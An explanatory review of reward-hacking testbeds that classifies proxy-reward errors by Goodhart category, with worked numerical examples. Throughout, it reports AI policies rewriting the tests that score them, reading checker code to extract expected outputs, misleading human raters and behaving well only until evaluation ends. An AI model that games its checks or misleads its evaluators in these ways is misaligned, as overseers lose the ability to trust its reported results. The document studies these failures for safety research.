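# Proxy errors in testbeds with a known true reward: which kinds are covered and which are missing

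## What is a testbed with a known true reward, and what is a proxy error?

A testbed with a known true reward is an experiment in which researchers train an AI system on a flawed measure of success, then grade it on the measure they care about, which they keep out of training. They use these testbeds to study reward hacking, where a system scores well on the flawed measure but does badly at the intended task. Reward hacking is hard to measure outside these experiments, because a developer who could compute the right measure would usually have trained on it. For a testbed, researchers therefore choose a task where they can compute the right measure.

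### Rewards, policies and proxies

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It observes a situation, acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to take well-rewarded actions more often. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, though researchers often use the word for the trained system itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random and the temperature fluctuates. After many rounds it turns the heater on when the room is cold, because doing so earned reward. The designer never wrote this rule and influenced the thermostat's behavior only through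 the reward.

A designer can write a formula for what a thermostat should do, but most tasks are harder to specify, so the literature separates two quantities. The true reward is what the designer wants the system to maximise, and the proxy reward is what the system trains on instead. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) explains that designers use a proxy when it is easier to measure or optimise. In its example of a recommender system, the engineers may care about users' well-being, but they have only clicks and watch time. The problem is worse for language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that nobody has a simple algorithm for truthfulness or safety.

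A well-known case of reward hacking is a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the phenomenon. Write $J$ for the total reward that a policy earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

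$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while a robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen gets 0 and 2. The proxy therefore ranks the two robots in the wrong order. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe, because no choice of rooms produces such a reversal.

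That safety mostly disappears once policies may choose actions at random, with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that every proxy is then hackable, apart from trivial cases (a constant reward, or two rewards that rank all policies alike). So knowing that a proxy can be hacked tells us little. Experiments are needed to find out whether training leads to the hack and how much true reward is lost.

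### The recipe

In almost all of these experiments, researchers choose a true reward that a computer can calculate, build a flawed proxy for it, train a policy on the proxy alone, and score the trained policy on the true reward.

Pan and colleagues did this with nine proxies in four simulated environments, one of which is a highway where cars merge from a ramp. The true reward penalized commuting time. The proxy replaced commuting time with the cars' average speed, which seems nearly equivalent. Small neural networks learned to let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the main road far outnumbered the stopped car and no longer had to brake. Average commuting time also rose, because the people in the stopped car made no progress. The researchers had both rewards,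 so they could see them diverge.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Countdown-Code* that a testbed needs two rewards that can diverge, and that the true one must be easy to compute exactly. Ordinary training on mathematics problems doesn't meet the first requirement, because checking the final answer is nearly the same as checking the goal and leaves no loophole. Large coding agents don't meet the second, because deciding whether they did the job properly takes laborious judgement. The *Countdown-Code* testbed wraps an arithmetic puzzle in two code files, one for the solution and one for the test, and lets the model edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the model's expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. A run that gets 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward is a hack by definition.

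This arithmetic also gives the simplest picture of a proxy error, which is the difference between proxy reward and true reward on a given behaviour. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) writes it as

$$\Delta(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) - R^*(s,a),$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $\hat{R}$ the proxy and $R^*$ the true reward. A model that rewrites the test to pass has an error of +1, and one that solves the puzzle has an error of 0.

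A proxy's average error can be badly misleading. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), instead measures how far the answer that maximises the proxy falls short of the best answer available. A proxy could be exact on 999 answers out of a thousand and still be useless if the remaining answer is terrible and has the highest score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that some departures from the true reward are harmless to training, or even help it. It also points out that the standard accuracy test for learned rewards counts every wrong ranking as equally bad, and that this accuracy often correlates poorly with how good the trained language model turns out to be. Which answers a proxy gets wrong therefore matters more than how many, and two testbeds with equally inaccurate proxies may be testing quite different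 things.

### When the proxy comes from people

A programmer wrote the proxy in the highway simulation, but chatbot developers mostly learn theirs from human choices, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's instructions. They then have people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, developers train the language model further to produce answers that score higher.

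The fitting usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which says that a person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability

$$P(i > j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}},$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds; a lead of 2 points means about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. The correctness of the answer a person picked appears nowhere in this calculation. If people reliably choose a wrong but well-written answer, a reward model that scores it higher is doing exactly what its training asks.

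An experimenter also needs a way to vary how strongly to optimize for the proxy. The simplest is best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The experimenter draws $n$ answers from the starting model, scores them all with the proxy, and keeps the top one. With $n = 1$ there is no selection, and a larger $n$ means more selection.

Reinforcement learning does change the model, so researchers want a measure that covers both. They generally use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the new distribution of answers, $\pi$, has moved from the starting one, $\pi_0$:

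$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The KL divergence between $\pi$ and the starting model is zero when the two are identical and grows as $\pi$ shifts towards answers that the starting model would rarely have given. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Because this grows only logarithmically, raising it further takes many more samples when $n$ is already large. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, named after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, reports that in the company's summarisation work, reinforcement learning could reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-n would take about 60,000 samples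 per question.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However many samples one draws, the KL divergence from the original model never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true value when each output is so improbable that the samples rarely include the same one twice. Gao and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL should be used to compare only runs of the same method.

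Optimising a policy hard enough against the proxy typically leads to overoptimisation, where the proxy keeps rising while the true reward rises for a while and then falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy doesn't exactly match the true reward.

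### Three layers of reward

The highway example needed only two rewards, but there are three when people supply the labels. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives each a symbol. $R^*$ is what the developer truly wants, such as a correct program. Establishing it typically takes experts without a time limit, often several of them, which costs too much to do at scale. $R^{\text{human}}$ is one person's judgment, made in limited time. That person may miss subtle errors and approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the cheap automatic score used in training, typically from a reward model fitted to such judgments. It inherits the rater's weaknesses and can add others.

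The proxy error then splits into two parts:

$$R^{\text{train}} - R^* = (R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{human}}) + (R^{\text{human}} - R^*).$$

The first bracket is a failure to reproduce the rater. The second is the rater's own departure from the truth, and where it is systematic it is rater error. Wen and colleagues argue that exploiting $R^{\text{train}}$ alone does less harm, because people who recognise a bad output can reject it. An output that exploits the rater gets past that check. (In their own experiments, ordinary training raised human approval with hardly any gain in correctness.)

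To illustrate the difference, suppose a question has four possible answers. A is careful and right, B is decent, C is wrong but fluently argued, and D is a jumble of phrases that the reward model happens to overrate.

| Answer | True reward $R^*$ | Rater's score $R^{\text{human}}$ | Training reward $R^{\text{train}}$ | Training minus rater | Rater minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | −1 | −1 |
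| B | 7 | 7 | 8 | +1 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 | +5 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 10 | +7 | +1 |

Training picks D, which has a training reward of 10 but a true reward of 2. Anyone who shows D to the rater will learn that something went wrong, because the rater gives it a 3. The developers might respond by collecting more comparisons and fitting a larger reward model, until the training reward equals the rater's score on every answer. Training then picks C, which raises the true reward from 2 to 4, still well below A's true reward of 9.

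If an experiment takes the rater's score as the truth, the proxy error in this second run is zero on all four answers. The policy has found the answer with the highest possible score, 9 out of 9, and the experimenters record a complete success.

Suppose the experimenters use best-of-n, and the starting model gives each answer a quarter of the time. A single draw then has an average true reward of 5.5 and an average rater's score of 6.75. When they select on the corrected training reward, the average true reward rises to 6.0 at best-of-2, falls to about 5.4 at best-of-4 (below the starting point), and sinks towards 4 as $n$ grows. This is overoptimisation, but the experimenters' graph doesn't show it, because the rater's average rises from 6.75 to 7.9 to 8.6 and on towards 9. With the old, faulty training reward, they would have seen the problem at once, because the rater's average already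 drops to 5.9 at best-of-2.

These numbers were chosen to illustrate the problem. If raters' mistakes were small and scattered, treating their scores as the truth would do little harm. OpenAI's account openly treats them that way. It grants that human preferences can fail to measure what people care about, but sets the issue aside, which may be a sensible way to isolate one problem. As a result, a falling or flat curve can be evidence only about the errors that the experimenters introduced or allowed. The highway testbed has no rater, so its only gap is between two formulas. Other testbeds use a person, a second reward model or a program's test suite in place of $R^*$, and each choice makes some errors measurable and leaves others undetected.

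## What are the four Goodhart categories, and what must a testbed contain to show each?

Scott Garrabrant's blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* separates four ways a measure can fail and illustrates each with basketball. Tall people tend to be better at the game, so a coach might pick players by height. Regressional Goodhart occurs because height is only a rough guide to ability. A random seven-footer would probably be worse than the best player, who was 6′3″. Extremal Goodhart occurs at extreme heights. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8′11″ and needed leg braces to walk. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone mistakes a correlation for a cause, for example by taking up basketball in order to grow taller. Adversarial Goodhart can occur when players know that the coach is looking at height, because they may lie about theirs.

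Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalized the four categories in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their models, a "regulator" (anyone setting a target) wants to achieve a goal $G$ but can act only on a measure $M$. In a testbed, $G$ is the true reward and $M$ is the proxy reward. The regulator can select only options with a high $M$ or intervene in the system to raise $M$. Selection is enough to produce regressional and extremal Goodhart, while causal Goodhart requires an intervention and adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent.

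### Regressional Goodhart

The model here is $M = G + N$, where $N$ is random noise unrelated to the goal. An option with a high $M$ probably has a high $G$, but it has probably been lucky with $N$ as well. If both are normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected goal for an option that measures $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(N)}.$$

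The fraction is the share of the measure's variance that comes from the goal. With equal variances it is one half, so a measured value of 3 predicts a goal value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is expected to be noise. If the noise has a quarter of the goal's variance, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8, and a measured value of 3 predicts a goal value of 2.4. The noise averages zero over all the options but is positive on average among the selected ones, because selection favours options whose noise raised their measured value.

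A measured 6 predicts a goal of 3 in the first case and 4.8 in the second. Both are lower than the measure, but the option with the highest measure is still the best bet. Garrabrant calls this category the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid. If the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising, experimenters can tell that something other than independent normal noise is involved.

Sometimes a statistician can correct for a measure's error and pick a better option. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, imagine a goal with a variance of 1 and a measure that is always off by exactly 10, up or down with even odds. An option measuring 11 must then have a goal of 1 or 21, and 21 is practically impossible. An option measuring −8 must have a goal of 2 or −18, and −18 is practically impossible. The second option is therefore almost certainly better, although its measure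 is far lower. When every option has normal noise of equal size, the correction shrinks all the estimates but leaves their order unchanged.

The assumption of normal noise matters because the tail of the error's distribution determines whether over-optimising a measure is merely useless for the goal or actively harmful, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. The danger comes from long tails, where enormous errors are not so rare. Dependence between error and goal can make things worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works through a case in which low values of the goal tend to come with large errors, and maximising the measure drives the goal towards zero, its lowest possible value. An experimenter who adds a little normal noise to a reward is therefore testing the mildest version of the problem.

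### Extremal Goodhart

In extremal Goodhart, selection picks options unlike those used to check the measure, and the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

One is model insufficiency, where the measure leaves out something that was too small to notice in the original data. Suppose an answer's true quality is $G = \ell - 0.05\,\ell^2$, where $\ell$ is its length in hundreds of words, and the measure's builders saw only answers of up to 200 words. In that range the squared term never exceeds 0.2, so the measure $M = \ell$ fits well. At 1,000 words $M$ is 10 and the true quality is 5, its maximum. At 2,000 words $M$ is 20 and the true quality is 0. The builders would need to see some long answers to find the error, since more short ones would hardly help.

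The other is a change of regime, where the measure was right over the observed range but different rules apply beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. Past that point, the damage at a given reading is greater than the records would suggest.

Garrabrant also gives a geometric version, which reproduces the rise and fall of overoptimisation. It starts with a cloud of points in which goal and measure tend to rise together, then removes every point outside a large circle around the centre. In a small sample, the point with the highest measure usually does well on the goal too. In a huge sample, the point with the highest measure lies at the edge of the circle and has only an average goal value. Without the circle, the goal would have kept rising.

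### Causal Goodhart

Causal Goodhart can arise when the regulator stops choosing among existing options and acts on the system to push the measure up. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places to act:

- **A shared cause.** Pupils' scores on two tests go together, partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher drills everyone in test-taking, both scores may rise, but one now says less about the other. The pupils need not be worse off, though further drilling achieves less and less.
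- **An intermediary.** Satisfied customers write good reviews, and good reviews raise a shop's rating. A shop that buys reviews gets the rating without the satisfaction.
- **The measure itself.** A teacher changes the grades, and nobody learns anything.

In Garrabrant's test, a failure is causal if it goes away when one picks a case that already has a high measure instead of making one. Best-of-$n$ sampling is roughly like picking and reinforcement learning is roughly like making, since only reinforcement learning changes the model. A loss that appears only under reinforcement learning is therefore a hint of a causal failure. It isn't proof, because reinforcement learning can also push the model further into unfamiliar cases, and because best-of-$n$ will also select cheating if the starting model occasionally cheats.

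Garrabrant wrote in his post that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, since most AI systems did not act in environments where it would be a problem. There is now an example in models that can edit the test that scores them, as in *Countdown-Code*.

### Adversarial Goodhart

In adversarial Goodhart, a second agent has its own goal and knows, or can guess, what the regulator measures. Manheim and Garrabrant's models differ in whether the regulator rewards that agent.

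Without a reward, they get what they call the Campbell's law case, after the principle that people corrupt a social indicator more the more it is used for decisions. Write $R$ for the regulator and $A$ for the agent:

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X.$$

$X$ is the error in the regulator's measure, and the agent favours options on which its own goal and this error are both large. The product in the formula is also high when both are very negative, but three made-up options show why this isn't a problem for the agent.

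| Option | Regulator's goal $G_R$ | Error $X$ | Regulator's measure $M_R$ | Agent's goal $G_A$ | Agent's measure $M_A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| S | 1 | −3 | −2 | −2 | 6 |

On its own, the regulator picks P and gets 4. If the agent first draws up a shortlist using its own measure, only Q and S remain. S would be a bad outcome for the agent, but the agent can count on the regulator to reject S. The regulator then picks Q, which is worth 0 to the regulator and 2 to the agent. The agent has made the errors in the regulator's measure work in its favour without changing the measure.

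With a reward, there is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. The British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them. In the model, the payment adds the regulator's measure to whatever the agent already wanted:

$$G_A^{\text{new}} = G_A^{\text{old}} + M_R.$$

The agent then finds a cause of the measure that the regulator overlooked, such as breeding. Manheim and Garrabrant add a non-causal variant, in which the agent selects so hard on the measure that it produces regressional or extremal failures.

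The adversarial category differs from the other three because the agent has another goal besides the measure. Reinforcement learning resembles this case in that developers use a reward to make a system pursue their measure. But a policy with no earlier goal has a $G_A^{\text{old}}$ of zero, so it only optimises the measure, and the other three categories cover its failures.

That aim also makes it hard to catch. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four kinds tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They point out that an adversary has a reason to behave until the test is over, and that adversaries arising from a system's own optimisation won't appear until that optimisation is powerful. An experiment that uses weak optimisation and scores the system only during training could miss them for both reasons.

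### From a designer's wish to running code

In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar (2019) tried to identify where each category enters the design of an AI system. A designer starts with a wish and chooses a formalism, such as a reward that depends on certain features of the world. Even the best reward within that formalism won't match the wish exactly, and Krakovna and Kumar class this gap as regressional.

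The designer then writes down an actual reward, which may not be the best one available. Krakovna and Kumar class these proxy-design errors as extremal. The racing boat that circles for power-ups is a case of a change of regime, because following the track scored well but circling turned out to score higher. A robot that breaks a vase because its reward ignores vases is a case of model insufficiency.

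Finally, someone implements the written reward as code on a computer. If the agent can interfere with the code or the computer, for instance by overwriting the reward, it can score highly without achieving the goal. Such tampering is classed as causal Goodhart.

They state two doubts about the scheme. First, a badly chosen formalism could be systematically wrong and so cause extremal failures, which blurs the line between the first two steps. Second, they are unsure where adversarial Goodhart belongs, because an adversary can exploit any difference between the proxy and the goal, so this kind of failure could occur anywhere between the wish and the code.

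The second doubt matters more for testbeds. The regressional, extremal and causal categories describe how a measure diverges from a goal, whereas the adversarial category describes who is exploiting the divergence. The same flawed reward model can be used in an experiment with an adversary and in one without, so we can't tell from a list of a proxy's flaws whether a testbed covers the adversarial category.

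### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers have since used "adversarial" more loosely. Gao and colleagues, who borrowed the four categories to interpret their experiments, applied it to a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) applies it to any optimiser that actively exploits the gap between the proxy and the true reward. One example is a coding agent that reads the source code of the program checking its work and extracts the expected outputs. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, this would be causal unless the agent had a goal other than passing the check.

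Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the related conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an agent will spend part of its effort on producing work that is harder to evaluate. They call this the "Campbell regime", but the agent in their model cares only about a mixture of what the evaluator rewards and what the designer wants, so it manipulates the evaluator without any third aim. They acknowledge that their analysis is only partial.

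A third meaning comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a neural network fail badly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a learned reward may be open to hacking if it takes "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that when a learned model supplies the reward, exploiting it is part of the training objective, and the "adversary" may be just gradient descent, the routine procedure for adjusting a network's weights. However, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that an agent usually can't feed the reward model any input it likes, and has to bring about the bad input through its actions.

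The three meanings pick out different events:

| Event | An agent with its own aim exploits the measure | The policy manipulates the proxy | Search finds a worst-case input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training drifts to a nonsense answer that the reward model overrates | No | No | Yes |
| A policy rewrites the test that scores it | Only if it wants something besides the score | Yes | No |
| A policy picks, from answers the evaluator can't tell apart, the one that serves its own aim | Yes | No | No |

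They also give different results on the same testbed. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then trained a policy to find answers that one small model scored high and another scored low. An answer met their strict criterion for success if the small model scored it above the starting model's average and the large one scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The policy trained for this search met the criterion on 100 per cent of test prompts. An ordinary policy, trained for three times its optimal length, met it on 1.34 per cent.

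The comparison is uneven because the search could use a second reward model and take the best of four attempts. Still, the small model had serious errors that ordinary training rarely reached. If "adversarial" means worst-case inputs, this testbed has plenty but usually lacks a search strong enough to find them. If it means manipulation, the testbed lacks a policy that can manipulate. If it means an agent with its own aim, a stronger search won't help, because the testbed contains no agent with an aim other than a high score.

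From here on, adversarial Goodhart means that an agent with its own aim exploits the measure, as Manheim and Garrabrant defined it. The worst-case meaning largely duplicates the extremal category, since the nonsense that a reward model scores too highly is mostly unlike its training data. The manipulation meaning overlaps heavily with the causal category. Under the narrow definition used here, a human rater's weakness for confident prose is an exploitable error, but it becomes part of an adversarial failure only when some agent uses it for its own ends.

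### Sorting errors by what they do to training

The Goodhart categories classify errors by how they arise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* classifies hacks by what the policy exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the environment around it. Neither scheme shows how much damage a given error will do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* addresses this by dividing errors into harmful, benign and beneficial, based on their effect on the true reward during training.

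The beneficial ones are the surprise. In the paper's simplest setting, training changes the score that determines an answer's probability at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. Common answers therefore move faster than rare ones. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 30 per cent, and everything else has −1. The average is −0.44. The best answer gets a push of 0.0144 and the mediocre answer one of 0.372, about 26 times as strong, so the policy piles onto the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. Its push becomes slightly negative, and the policy heads for the best answer instead. The proxy is less accurate, and training on it works better.

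Errors are usually benign if they affect answers that score below the starting average, or answers that the starting model almost never gives. In the proof, the probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially as training goes on, so an error on a rare answer that is safe to ignore in a short run may not be in a long one. The theory also assumes a single prompt and a policy much simpler than a language model, though the experiments with real language models suggest the same conclusions.

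Work on verifiers, the programs that mark answers right or wrong during training, supports the general idea. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that when a verifier wrongly accepts some behaviour, the effect depends mainly on how often the starting model already shows that behaviour and how well the behaviour fits the true reward. In one comparison, the verifier accepted wrong numerical answers close to the correct one, either on both sides of it or on only one side. Models learned to exploit both versions, but the one-sided version did more harm, apparently because it pushed the model steadily towards over- or underestimating. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), concludes that the harm depends less on a verifier's error rate than on whether the model being trained can find and reproduce the error, but adds that the evidence is strong only in a narrow set of settings.

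### What each category requires

To show a Goodhart category, a testbed needs the matching kind of error and a policy that can reach it. Attributing a loss to that category also requires a comparison in which only the ingredient specific to that category changes.

| Category | What the testbed must contain | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Noise in the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward | The same proxy with more or less noise |
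| Extremal | A region where the proxy is wrong, which nobody sampled when building it and which training can reach | Weak against strong optimisation, or a proxy rebuilt with data from that region |
| Causal | A route to a high measure that bypasses the goal | The same task with that route open and closed |
| Adversarial | An agent with its own aim, and an evaluator with a weakness it can exploit | The same evaluator facing an equally capable agent without the aim |

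An experimenter can create the first three ingredients by editing a reward or an environment. An aim is harder to supply. The experimenter must either train it into the policy deliberately or wait for it to emerge and then show that it has. Scores alone aren't enough to show this, because a policy that flatters its evaluator to get a reward may give exactly the same answers as one that does so to get something else. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to put them in a situation where the reward and the other aim favor different actions.

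## Which Goodhart categories do hand-written proxy rewards fall into?

A hand-written proxy reward is an explicit formula, so its error is usually easy to state. Pan and colleagues wrote nine of them for four simulated environments, and later researchers have reused several. Most of the proxies that did damage are extremal, and at least one is also partly causal. The mildest proxies are hard to classify. None of the nine is adversarial.

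### The nine proxies and their results

In the traffic environment, the policy drives a few cars among simulated human drivers, either at a highway on-ramp or in a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one. In the COVID environment, it tightens or loosens social-distancing rules for a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. It receives test results but not the true number of infections. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river. In the glucose environment, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

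Pan and colleagues sort their proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy includes the same things as the true reward but gets their relative importance wrong. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with a scope error measures only part of the relevant area or period.

| Environment | What the proxy does | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
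|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Replaces commuting time with speed | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No | – |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
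| Atari | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | – |
| Atari | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | Ontological | No | – |
| Glucose | Replaces the patient's costs with health risk | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxy rewards: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. In four of those five cases, the fall was sudden. Beyond a certain network size, the policy switched to a different behaviour, which the researchers call a phase transition.

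These counts are small and depend on how the proxies are sorted. Ignoring political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the proxy that ignores it could equally count as a misweighting. Moving that proxy would change the tally to two of five misweightings and two of three ontological errors.

A "no" in the table also doesn't establish that a proxy is harmless. The Atari misweighting is listed as harmless, but a graph in the same paper shows its true reward rising and then falling as training goes on. The table seems to record only what happened as the networks got larger, while the graph varies the length of training. The "no" for the acceleration proxy is also doubtful. In a separate experiment, one of the researchers labelled policies as acceptable or problematic, and 7 of the 10 policies from the misweighted on-ramp were labelled problematic. That on-ramp proxy appears to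 be the acceleration proxy, although the labels only compared policies with one another. The table's figure of one in four is therefore best read as a minimum for the share of misweightings that are harmful.

### Misweighting is a tilt, not noise

Suppose a policy can produce any amounts of two good things, $x$ and $y$, as long as $x^2 + y^2 \le 1$. The true reward is $x + y$. The best policy produces about 0.71 of each, for a true reward of 1.41.

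Suppose the designer gives $y$ half its proper weight, so the proxy is $x + 0.5y$. The policy that maximises this proxy produces 0.89 of $x$ and 0.45 of $y$. Its true reward is 1.34, about 5 per cent below the best. If the proxy leaves out $y$, the policy produces only $x$ and gets a true reward of 1, about 29 per cent below the best. In general, the fraction lost is $1 - \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the true weights and the proxy's weights. The angle is 18° in the first case and 45° in the second.

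The results resemble regressional Goodhart because the policy the proxy favours is still fairly good, but the cause is different. In Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional model, the error is random noise, which a designer could reduce by averaging several measurements. When the proxy gives $y$ half its true weight, the error is exactly $-0.5y$. Measuring again gives the same error, which always favours policies that neglect $y$.

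Misweighting isn't a typical extremal error either. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. A designer could discover a wrong weight by interpolation, from ordinary cases in which $x$ and $y$ vary. Krakovna and Kumar class all badly written rewards as extremal, but that label fits misweighting poorly.

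The loss in this example is small because the possible policies form a smooth curve. Suppose instead there are only two policies, A with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.2$, and B with $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0.9$. B is truly better, by 1.4 to 1.2. B still scores higher under a proxy that gives $y$ a weight of 0.72, but with a weight of 0.70 A scores higher, and choosing it loses 14 per cent of the true reward. A similar jump may explain why the lane-change misweighting led to a sudden fall, since a small network may be unable to learn a policy like A, while a larger one may find it.

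Whether a set of weights is safe also depends on the true values. In another version of their cleaning robot example, Skalse and colleagues use a proxy that gives one point for each clean room. If the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, the proxy never ranks two sets of rooms in the wrong order. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (two points, worth 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen (one point, worth 3).

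### Leaving something out can cost without limit

In the circle example, $y$ could fall no lower than zero when the proxy ignored it. The outcome can be much worse when the neglected quantity has no such limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that a person values, where a robot can raise some only by lowering others. The robot's proxy includes only some of these attributes. They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower it further to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

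That may be tolerable. In their example, a recommender system has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Optimizing a proxy that counts only two attributes gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, the same 29 per cent loss as before. The system starts with high diversity and well-being, so the total rises for a while and then falls below its starting value, whichever two attributes the designers choose.

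Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under roughly two conditions, any proxy that leaves out an attribute eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off, whatever algorithm the robot uses. First, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than any given level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

For example, if the constraint is instead $e^x + e^y \le 2$ and the true reward is still $x + y$, the policy can keep gaining a little $x$ by giving up more and more $y$.

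| Weight on $y$ in the proxy | $x$ | $y$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | −0.41 | −0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | −3.92 | −3.24 |
| 0 | approaches 0.69 | falls without limit | falls without limit |

Leaving a quantity out can be much worse than giving it too little weight. Halving the weight on $y$ does little harm, and even a weight of 0.01 eventually stops the fall. With a weight of zero, the policy keeps lowering $y$ for gains in $x$ too small to see in the table.

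A small error in the weights can still be unsafe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example where the proxy wrongly rewards an intermediate step towards the goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward $M$, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. Waiting at the intermediate step earns only $M/20$, but does so repeatedly. The policy with the highest average proxy reward therefore waits there forever instead of reaching the goal.

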